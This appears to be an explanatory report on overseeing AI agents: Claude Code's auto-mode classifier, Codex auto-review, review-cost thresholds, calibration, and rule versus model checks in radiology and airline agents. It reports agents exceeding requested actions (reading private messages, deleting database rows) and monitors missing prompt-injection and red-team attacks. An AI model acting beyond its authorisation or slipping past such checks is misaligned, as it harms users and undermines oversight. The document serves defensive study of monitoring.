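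A survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), makes the testers' behaviour believable. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. A manager therefore can't assume that someone who reads code carefully also reads permission prompts carefully.

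Warning developers about the danger may not help much. In the same survey, 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Reviewers of agents' finished code show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents proposed. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Their growing trust may have been partly justified, but approval of changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects.

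People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went too far. They saw plain descriptions instead of commands, faced only 18 prompts, and had good reason to refuse more than a third of them.

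A second group in Yan's experiment saw only the ten actions a model had flagged, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. Removing the eight safe prompts did not improve decisions, perhaps because eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. A third group wrote its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. It blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked. Claude Code also lets users write the first layer of rules, which protects them only if they use it to forbid some actions.

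### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, but only 3% of individual actions. Evidently many of the same users do read plans and object to them.

A plan usually appears once, before the work starts, and describes the agent's intentions in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. Judging a command takes technical knowledge and interrupts the user's other work. This suggests that both the type of question and how often it appears affect whether people review what they are approving, although the comparison can't separate the two. Plans may also contain more problems than commands do. Rejecting a plan is an ordinary part of the conversation, since the option reads "No, keep planning", and many rejections probably concern design quality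 rather than safety.

Reviewing plans makes good use of what people know. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task, 51% said it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding before it causes damage, and the person who set the task is best placed to notice it.

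*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Devin, another coding agent, among the systems that ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. But users who approve a plan have not reviewed the commands the agent later chooses to carry it out. Once a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the standard options are to continue in auto mode or to review each edit by hand. The first option combines a person's judgement of the aim with an automatic check of the steps.

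### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

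These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look much safer even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions.

Users also chose their mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode for such work and checks each action himself. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that can cause serious harm, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. A fairer comparison would assign the mode at random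 and count harm in a sample of all sessions, flagged or not.

Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of Gusto's session transcripts since mid-May contained a block, which the company takes as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce a similar figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 independent safe actions has a 9.5% chance of at least one false block. To show that the blocks are useful, Gusto would need to examine some of them and count how many stopped something harmful.

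### What the classifier misses

In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from its employees' real sessions. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions include only those that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so, like the laboratory errors in Barcelona, they leave out any that nobody noticed.

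The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first blocked. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions, as Zhongshan Hospital did when it revised its laboratory rules.

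In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The user would know whether they had agreed, which is one reason to keep asking them about important actions. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently on deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found that it missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions.

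Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic made changes, it missed 7% in a second test. Some attacks in that test were new to Anthropic, so the improvement doesn't come only from fixing known examples.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material that it reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. By the statistical rule of three, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, or about 4% if repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way. The test is also weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded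 against the latest models even without auto mode.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the planted commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which would limit the damage from anything the classifier misses.

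### Codex and the work that people still review

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands but can't normally reach the network. It used to ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent can now decide instead. In the paper's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox, and the reviewing agent approves 713 of the other 720. Of the seven it denies, four lead to a safer alternative and three to a question for the user, who would previously have been asked about all 720.

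The reviewing agent approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved, and denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent under review went too far. This high approval rate is another reason not to treat 97% approval as proof of careless review. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer could be misled in some of their tests, and that it never checks actions inside the sandbox.

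Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A limit based on recent reviews suits long sessions better than Claude Code's limit of 20 total denials, which scattered false alarms could trigger in a very long session. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to adjust the sandbox to fit their normal work instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. Similarly, Iowa's blood count laboratory reduced its review work by changing the rule that caused it.

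Some users of auto mode still review certain actions because of who they affect. Vorwerck describes a Nuro engineer who checks every code review Claude Code writes for colleagues before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. The classifier might find nothing wrong with such a message, but the sender can't take it back. These users hold actions because the actions are important, much as Rimac and colleagues recommend holding every critical value, whether or not anyone suspects an error.

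Anthropic extended the new default during the autumn, and by 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, which refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged for it in advance. Sessions also start in manual mode at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, so a hospital with those settings has to choose auto mode.

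## Language model moderation: setting a threshold from the costs of error and review

Claude Code's classifier blocks or allows most risky actions without asking a person. A content moderation system, which judges whether posts and videos break a set of rules, can also send doubtful cases to a person, so its deployer must decide how much doubt justifies a review. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, set this threshold by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of an error. They based the cost of a review on reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error on the customers a business would expect to lose through undetected errors, so harm to the people who see the content counts only if it drives customers away.

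### From a label to a reviewer

The system handles each item in four steps:

1. A language model receives the item and the definition of one kind of harmful content. It answers with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, or 3 if the definition doesn't settle the case.
2. Software collects signals of how reliable that answer is. Language models assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the software can measure how strongly the model favoured its chosen digit over the others. It also records the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, and whether the answer was a 2 or a 3.
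3. A second, much simpler statistical model combines these signals into a score, which estimates the probability that the label is right. The researchers trained it on items whose correct labels they already had.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the label goes to a person. Otherwise it stands.

For example, a model might label a video of a burning truck "no" for military conflict, with a probability of 55% for "no" and 40% for "yes", but give a stated confidence of 90. The second model could learn from past errors to give more weight to the narrow gap between the probabilities than to the stated confidence.

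The digits 2 and 3 are also useful for deciding who should handle the case. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending items with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using gaps in the definition to update the moderation policy. They also tried asking the model to reason step by step before answering, but left this out because it raised the model's confidence without making that confidence more reliable.

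### When a review is worth its cost

Whether to review an output depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the output is wrong
- *L*, the loss if a wrong output goes out
- *k*, the chance that a reviewer fixes a wrong output
- *c*, the cost of a review

Releasing the output without review costs *pL* on average. Reviewing it costs *c*, plus *p*(1 − *k*)*L* for errors that the reviewer fails to fix. Review is therefore cheaper when *c* + *p*(1 − *k*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to:

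*p* × *k* × *L* > *c*

The deployer should hold any output whose probability of error exceeds *c*/(*kL*).

Suppose a review costs $1, an error costs $20 and an output has an 8% chance of being wrong. Releasing it costs $1.60 on average. Whether review is cheaper depends on the reviewer:

| Share of errors the reviewer fixes | Average cost with review | Hold if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
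| 100% | $1.00 | 5% |
| 80% | $1.32 | 6.25% |
| 50% | $1.80 | 10% |
| 13.6% | $2.38 | 37% |

If a reviewer fixes only half the errors, reviewing this output costs more than releasing it unread. The last row uses the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. If reviewers fixed less than 5% of errors, review would always cost more than it saved, even for an output that was certain to be wrong.

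Failed reviews also use up time that could have gone to other cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI-flagged checks of food assistance payments in the United States. In the simulation, 17 jurisdictions reached the target when reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that AI had flagged, and 21 did when reviewers corrected all of them.

The rule so far assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. If the reviewer in the 80% row also wrongly changed 5% of correct outputs, and each such change cost $20, the average cost of review would rise from $1.32 to $2.24. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) states that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the outputs that the system holds. A reviewer who is right on 90% of those outputs lowers accuracy if the model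 is right on 95% of them.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends estimating these rates by counting four outcomes separately: errors reviewers correct, errors they accept, correct outputs they change, and cases they pass on as unresolved. Counting the errors reviewers accept requires planted errors, as in Anthropic's study, or a second, independent check.

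Different kinds of error may need different thresholds. Yu and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a river is warm enough to harm salmon. In their illustrative costs, missing a dangerous day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false warning costs 3 times as much as a review. If the reviewer is always right, a "safe" prediction should go to review when its chance of error exceeds 1%, and a "dangerous" prediction when its chance of error exceeds 33%. Someone deploying a moderation model could likewise set a lower threshold for posts the model labels harmless than for posts it labels harmful.

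Reviewing an output can delay other work. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in the cost of a review, so the threshold rises as reviewers' time becomes scarcer. If a deployer can do only a fixed number of reviews, Yu and colleagues show that it should review the outputs with the largest expected saving and stop early if the expected saving reaches zero.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer would apply such a rule. Its prompt set a full check at 27 minutes and the loss from a released error at 10 hours, so checking saved time on average whenever the error rate exceeded 4.5%. The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, and it switched close to the break-even rate. At an error rate of 5%, where the expected time lost was almost the same either way, it made a full check in 54% of cases.

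### What the moderation system saved

Bachar and colleagues used two datasets. One has 1,680 English texts covering hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering death and military conflict, drugs and alcohol, and children's content. They compared their trained score with three simpler signals: the probability of the chosen answer, the gap between that probability and the second-highest one, and the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. They also compared it with never reviewing anything.

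On the texts, the trained score had a lower cost than the best simple signal for all seven models tested. The largest reduction was 71%, for gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. But the formula behind this figure adds a cost for each released error and subtracts a value for each caught one, so it counts the benefit of a catch twice. The table recalculates the cost for gpt-4o-mini as reviews plus released errors. For this, I worked out the numbers of caught errors from the paper's accuracy scores and assumed that reviewers fix every error they receive.

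| | No review | Best simple signal | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels reviewed, of about 900 | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught, of 150 | 0 | 117 | 105 |
| Errors released | 150 | 33 | 45 |
| Cost by the paper's formula | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| Reviews plus released errors | $127 | $207 | $118 |

The trained score still costs 43% less than the best simple signal, mainly because it needs fewer than half as many reviews. But it saves only 7% compared with no review, and that saving disappears if reviewers fix fewer than about 90% of the errors they receive.

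The saving is small because the study puts the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error. At that ratio, even a perfect reviewer lowers the total cost only if more than 64% of the held labels are wrong, and 71% were. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, the same decisions would cut the total cost by 60%. The paper's own test of other cost ratios doesn't help because it gives this model's relative cost as 78, 38 and 178 as reviews become more expensive, although at a fixed threshold the cost can only rise.

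The double counting also makes the formula's threshold too high. With accurate scores and perfect reviewers, the cost rule would hold labels that score below 0.36 for review. The paper's formula would hold those below 0.68, which is too many. In practice, the researchers tuned the threshold on separate data and found the best value near 0.5.

About one label in six was wrong in this test. If only 2% were wrong, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would fall from 71% to about 20%, so a deployer with fewer errors would need to reset the threshold using its own data.

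Results on the videos were less consistent. The trained score cut the cost by 41% for gpt-4o-mini, but for two of the nine models the cost was higher than with no review, even when calculated with the paper's formula.

A better ranking of errors doesn't always lower costs. Yu and colleagues compared a trained estimate of risk with Chow's rule, a simple form of selective prediction in which a model leaves a case unanswered when its confidence in its best answer is too low. The trained estimate ranked errors slightly better but cost 0.567 review units a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule. It had to identify risks near 1% after training on only 1,195 days of data, and it sent 44% of days to review, while Chow's rule sent 31%.

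### Errors that a reviewer can fix

The cost rule treats *k*, the chance that a reviewer fixes an error, as the same for every output. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that it varies. A reviewer can quickly correct a wrong number if the right one is in the cited table. An answer that overstates the scope of a study may look more suspicious but be much harder to repair. If reviewers have time for only one, they may do more good by checking the less suspicious answer.

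Park and colleagues therefore rank answers by risk × chance of repair × severity, divided by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers built from public financial and scientific data, half of them deliberately wrong. At a 20% budget, reviewers could check 144 answers:

| Lower is better | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers not reviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
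| Wrong answers remaining after repair | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Remaining errors, weighted by severity | 54.9% | 66.8% |

The two methods nearly tie in the first row because both used almost all of their reviews on wrong answers. With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of them unreviewed. But ranking by risk selected about 43 errors that the benchmark counts as repairable, while ranking by review value selected about 102.

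The gain came with lower coverage of the more serious errors, as the last row shows. In one run, the review-value method covered 93% of the wrong numbers but none of the answers that overstated their scope. The gain also depends on the researchers' assumptions about which errors are easy to repair. It disappeared when they raised two of the underlying ratings by 0.2.

No people took part in the test. The benchmark counts only repairs that follow from the available data, so a reviewer who recognises a wrong answer and withholds it gets no credit. If withholding counted as success, the two methods would be almost equal, and the errors left after ranking by risk would be less severe. The objection is therefore strongest where someone must correct a wrong answer and send it out rather than withhold it. A content moderator only needs to change a label, so the chance of repair depends mostly on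 whether the moderator can tell which label is right.

### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

The cost rule also depends on a trustworthy estimate of the probability of error. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, such as when it is right on 90% of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence. If a review costs $1, an error costs $20 and the reviewer fixes 80% of errors, a deployer would release any answer with a stated confidence above 93.75%. But if 10% of those answers were wrong, releasing one would cost $2 on average, while reviewing it would cost $1.40.

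*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A deployer who routes outputs by stated confidence therefore releases too many answers where errors are common and reviews too many where they are rare.

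Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some of the questions could be answered only by someone who had been at a particular place. The study used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

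The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so equal scores can come from different abilities to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that ability matters for routing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5%. To reach 0.105, the volunteer must have been considerably better than Gemini at telling right answers from wrong ones, although one person is a small sample.

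Calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Scale AI measures models' stated confidence on 2,500 very difficult questions, and *Humanity's Last Exam* includes its February 2026 figures for the two models that did best on ConfidenceBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 34.4% and a calibration error of 46%.

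Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer confident errors in more recent models, either. In a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate.

A model's internal signals may indicate whether its answer is correct better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it tested, which was almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the confidence signal to match the accuracy signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Deployers who can reach a model only through a company's servers usually can't make this adjustment.

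Deployers can still compare stated confidence with results on their own data. If answers stated with 95% confidence are right 85% of the time, the deployer can treat a stated 95% as 85%. This works only if less confident answers are wrong more often. In a 200-answer pilot by Park and colleagues, reviewing the 20% with the lowest stated confidence left 76% of the wrong answers unreviewed, compared with 80% for a random choice. When a language model checked the answers and supplied the risk scores, 64% of the wrong answers went unreviewed.

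### Asking a larger model, then a person

A separate check can also come before human review. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a cascade that starts with a small model. Software prompts a model to judge whether the answer is right, measures the probability of "yes" rather than "no", and adjusts that probability using 100 examples with known answers. If the adjusted probability is too low, a larger model answers the question again. If the estimate at either stage is too uncertain, the question goes to a human expert.

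The larger model checked answers better than the small one. On easy science questions, when the larger model did the checking, the cascade gained 118% more accuracy per unit of computing cost than simply switching to the larger model did. When the small model checked its own answers, the cascade gained 4% less. Neither arrangement clearly helped on medical questions.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 questions from each of four sets, counting each error as 1 and each referral to the expert as 0.1, plus a small amount for computing. The cascade had a lower total than either model alone on three sets, but showed no clear advantage on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams. The simulation treats the expert's answer as always correct, so *k* is 1. With a less reliable expert, fewer referrals would be worthwhile.

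The cascade also adjusts its thresholds as it runs, but it receives the correct answer only for questions that reach the expert, so it gets no feedback when it releases a confident wrong answer. Sending the expert a random sample of released answers as well would help correct this.

### An audit system that failed its own certification

A low error rate on a test may not guarantee a low rate in use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *VERA-8B*, trained a model to find signs of accounting risk in companies' filings to the American financial regulator. The system reports a risk automatically only if its confidence is high enough and it can quote supporting evidence from the filing. It clears a filing automatically if it is confident that there is no such evidence, and sends everything else to a person.

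On 310 test filings, the system handled 258 (83.2%) without review and got five of those (1.94%) wrong. All 182 automatic clearances were correct. The five errors were among the 76 filings in which the system automatically reported a risk, so 6.6% of those reports were wrong, even though every one quoted evidence that passed the system's checks. The correct answers came from the researchers' own rules about what counts as evidence, so the test doesn't show how often an experienced auditor would disagree with the system.

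Liu and Chen had decided in advance to certify the system only if the upper limit on its rate of wrongly accepted decisions, allowing for sample size, was low enough. The limit was too high, so they issued no certificate. They don't report its value, but they had set aside only 99 filings for this purpose. If a quarter of those led to automatic reports, as in the test, there would have been about 24 reports. Even if none of them contained errors, the true error rate could have been as high as about 12%, by the statistical rule of three. Lowering that limit to 2% would take about 150 error-free reports.

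## An agent writing to radiology records: fixed rules and model judges compared

Liu and Chen's audit system sometimes reported a risk wrongly even though it had quoted real evidence. Agents that write to medical records can likewise cite a genuine document about the right patient and still make a false statement. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin tested six agents on fictional patients to measure how often this happens and how far automatic checks reduce it.

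### The task and the checks

The agents had three kinds of job. They recorded whether anyone had told the treating doctor about a finding, drafted the radiology section for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment), and updated the status of recommended follow-up scans. The researchers prepared 48 cases. They made a second version of 43 of them, in which one document from outside the department contained a plausible but misleading statement. In one case, a letter from another hospital put a collapsed lung on the left, while the department's own report put it on the right. Unlike a prompt injection, these statements contained no instructions to the agent.

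An agent could open documents freely. To write something, it had to submit a structured statement giving the finding, its certainty and the supporting document. Software checked each write before it took effect. If the software blocked it, the agent received the reason and could revise the write twice. Each agent worked through all 91 versions under three arrangements:

- **Permissions only:** the software checked that the agent had permission to act, that the entry was in a valid format and that it concerned a single patient.
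- **Fixed rules:** the software also applied eleven rules to each write.
- **Rules and a model:** a language model, Gemma-4-31B, also reviewed every write that passed the rules. It could see all the documents available to the agent, and it checked, for example, whether a "possible" finding had become "definite".

Some of the eleven rules have a rough laboratory counterpart:

| Radiology rule | Closest laboratory practice |
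|---|---|
| The cited document exists in the cited version | None, since instruments don't invent samples |
| It belongs to the same patient and examination | Delta check for mix-ups |
| It is the current version, unless the agent marks the statement as historical | Stopping release when the last quality control result is too old |
| A claimed event, such as a telephone call, is on record | Log of critical value calls |
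| The software rejects any status claim for which it has no check | Holding a result that arrives with an unfamiliar instrument message |

Most of these rules compare a claim with the record's labels, such as the patient, date and version, whereas a laboratory's consistency checks compare one measurement with another. Documents include the patient's name, so software can check identity directly, which it can't do with a blood sample. But none of these rules tests whether a document's medical content is true.

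In one case, a CT scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lung, and nobody had recorded telling the patient's doctor. A chest X-ray report from the day before included a note that someone had phoned its findings through. An agent running on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, listed the X-ray finding in the CT summary as already communicated, which could have led staff to think the doctor knew about the clot. The rule on matching examinations blocked the write. The agent then removed the line, asked for someone to tell the doctor about the clot, and finished correctly.

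### What each arrangement stopped

The study's main measure was the share of attempts with at least one serious error, meaning one that could immediately affect the patient's care. These figures are averages across the six agents:

| | Permissions only | Fixed rules | Rules and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a serious error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| – without misleading document | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
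| – with misleading document | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Writes blocked, in 546 attempts | – | 196 | 595 |
| Blocks that were justified | – | 71 (36%) | 191 (32%) |

Together the checks removed about a third of the serious errors. The rules' 2.8-point reduction could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 6.1 points fewer to 0.5 more), while the model's further 3.5-point reduction probably was not. The researchers never ran the model without the rules, so it could catch only the errors that the rules had left, and the results don't show that it is the better check.

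The totals also depend heavily on one scoring decision. Some agents mentioned an open question but did not file the formal query that the task required. The study usually counted this as a serious error, but in a second analysis the researchers counted it as a medium one. Averaging the second set of results for the six agents gives serious error rates of 12.0% without checks, 11.0% with the rules, and 8.3% with both the rules and the model judges. The checks still remove about a third of the serious errors, but the rules account for only one percentage point of that reduction. Software that filed a query whenever an agent mentioned an open question might therefore prevent more serious errors than both checks did together.

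About two-thirds of the rules' blocks stopped correct work. Half of these unnecessary blocks (63 of 125) came from the rule against status claims with no defined check, which mostly stopped ordinary statements that a task was complete. If the researchers had written a check that let those 63 through, 53% of the remaining blocks would have been justified.

Unnecessary blocks did not reduce the share of tasks completed correctly, because the agents could revise their writes. But if each block went to a person, reviewing them would take a lot of time. With both checks, there were 404 unnecessary blocks and the equivalent of about 34 fewer attempts with a serious error, or roughly 12 unnecessary blocks for each attempt spared a serious error. An attempt can also fail without a serious error. In the collapsed lung case, the checks wrongly blocked one agent's summary four times. The agent asked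 for clarification and finished without a serious error, but never saved the summary.

The choice of agent made more difference than the checks:

| Attempts with a serious error | Permissions only | Fixed rules | Rules and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 20.8% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.9% | 21.9% | 17.7% |
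| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.9% | 17.7% | 14.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 27.1% | 21.9% | 14.6% |

With permissions alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made fewer serious errors than any other agent did with both checks. With 48 cases, the estimates are imprecise, and Claude's 7.3% could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. Another Claude model helped draft the cases, which may have given Sonnet 5.5 an advantage.

### Errors that passed both checks

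The agents rarely went wrong by overlooking the misleading document. They opened it in 83% of attempts, whether or not a serious error followed, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote cited it. In one case, a family doctor's letter said the patient had reported having a recommended MRI elsewhere with a normal result, but no report was available. The agent should have left the question open and asked for clarification. Four of the six agents made a serious error in this case with permissions only, and three still did with both checks.

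Sometimes a block removed only part of an error. One agent relied on an older scan from another hospital and tried to record a lung clot as "definitely absent" in what it presented as a final report. A rule blocked the write because no final report existed. The agent then deleted the claim that the report was final but still recorded the clot as absent. A serious error remained in 41 (24%) of the 170 attempts that had at least one justified block. Counting justified blocks therefore overstates how much harm the checks prevent.

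A more capable checking model did not reduce serious errors. For two of the agents, Eminovic and colleagues replaced Gemma with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Blocks fell from 240 to 135, but 18.2% of attempts had a serious error, compared with 16.1% before. The increase in errors could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors are based on misleading content that looks well supported, which a better model may be just as likely to accept.

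### Known defects and fixed rules

Rules look much stronger when their authors know what to look for. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, studied agents that change the settings of computer networks. Before the system accepts a change as complete, it collects a file of observations from the routers. The researchers took six correct files and made four altered versions of each:

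- One contained an outdated snapshot.
- One attributed output to a command that was not part of the agreed checks.
- One relied on an observation that a later one contradicted.
- One presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a device.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, reviewed every file three times. Both accepted all six correct files and all 24 altered ones every time, so repeating a review or adding the second model would not have caught any of the altered files. A small rule-based checker accepted the six correct files and rejected all 24 altered ones.

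The researchers had written that checker for these four defects, so its perfect score shows only that the rules worked as intended. It would probably miss other kinds of defect. Six correct files are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate, and newer models might do better than these two. The result is still a good reason not to leave precisely definable defects to a model's judgement.

A study of airline bookings compares fixed rules and model judges more directly. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, turned an airline's written policy into fixed rules for a simulated customer service agent. With the rules, the share of actions changing a booking that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, counting only the parts of the policy that the researchers had put into checkable form. The agent completed 47.6% of tasks with the rules and 47.2% when a model checked its actions instead,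 but each run took 74% longer with the model.

The rules probably achieved so much more here than in radiology because a booking system stores most of the facts they need, such as ticket type. A hospital record has no field showing that an outside letter is mistaken.

Models can also misjudge facts that software could look up. In one test from *PolicyGuard* (2026), a checking model accepted an agent's claim that a gift card covered a fare difference, but the booking system refused the payment because the balance was too low. Another checking model applied its checklist too literally and rejected a customer's "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment."

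Fixed rules need checking too. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) audited theirs one at a time in *Reason Less, Verify More*, much as Iowa's blood count laboratory did. A rule on cancelling bookings blocked 161 actions, all correctly. A rule on baggage blocked 42, only two of them correctly.

Rules do worst when a harmful action looks the same as a harmless one. Reading a stored password, for example, may be routine maintenance or the start of a theft. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) tested a set of mostly such actions. Fixed rules classified 48% of the cases correctly, and model judges about 84%. Adding hand-written rules raised the rules' overall accuracy to 56% but did not improve it in the categories that depended on intent. The test cases were selected, so these percentages may not apply to ordinary use.

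### How many actions to review at once

A deployer who uses a model to check an agent's plan also has to decide how many actions the model should review at a time. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found that reviewing longer stretches made models more likely to reject a plan but no better at telling good plans from bad. For one model on retail tasks, going from two actions at a time to eight raised sensitivity from 80% to 97%, but it also raised the share of correct plans rejected from 19% to 94%. A deployer who measured only sensitivity would have chosen eight.

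Missing information seems to be a major cause. When a model reviews eight actions before any of them has run, it can't see the results that the later ones depend on. With those results supplied, the model rejected 29% of the correct eight-action plans. There were only 31 correct retail plans, but all six models in the study did best when reviewing one or two actions, both on retail tasks and on a second set of tasks.

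### Dividing the work between rules, models and people

Fixed rules suit anything that software can look up, such as whether a document exists or a telephone call is on record. A model is more useful where the answer depends on what a text means. One of the Berlin cases needed both kinds of check. An agent recorded the investigation of a growing lung nodule as complete and cited an invented quotation as support. The checking model blocked the claim because the quotation was not in the report, which a simple text search could also have found. When the agent resubmitted the claim with a genuine quotation, the model blocked it again because the latest report recommended a biopsy. That contradiction would be hard to anticipate in a fixed rule.

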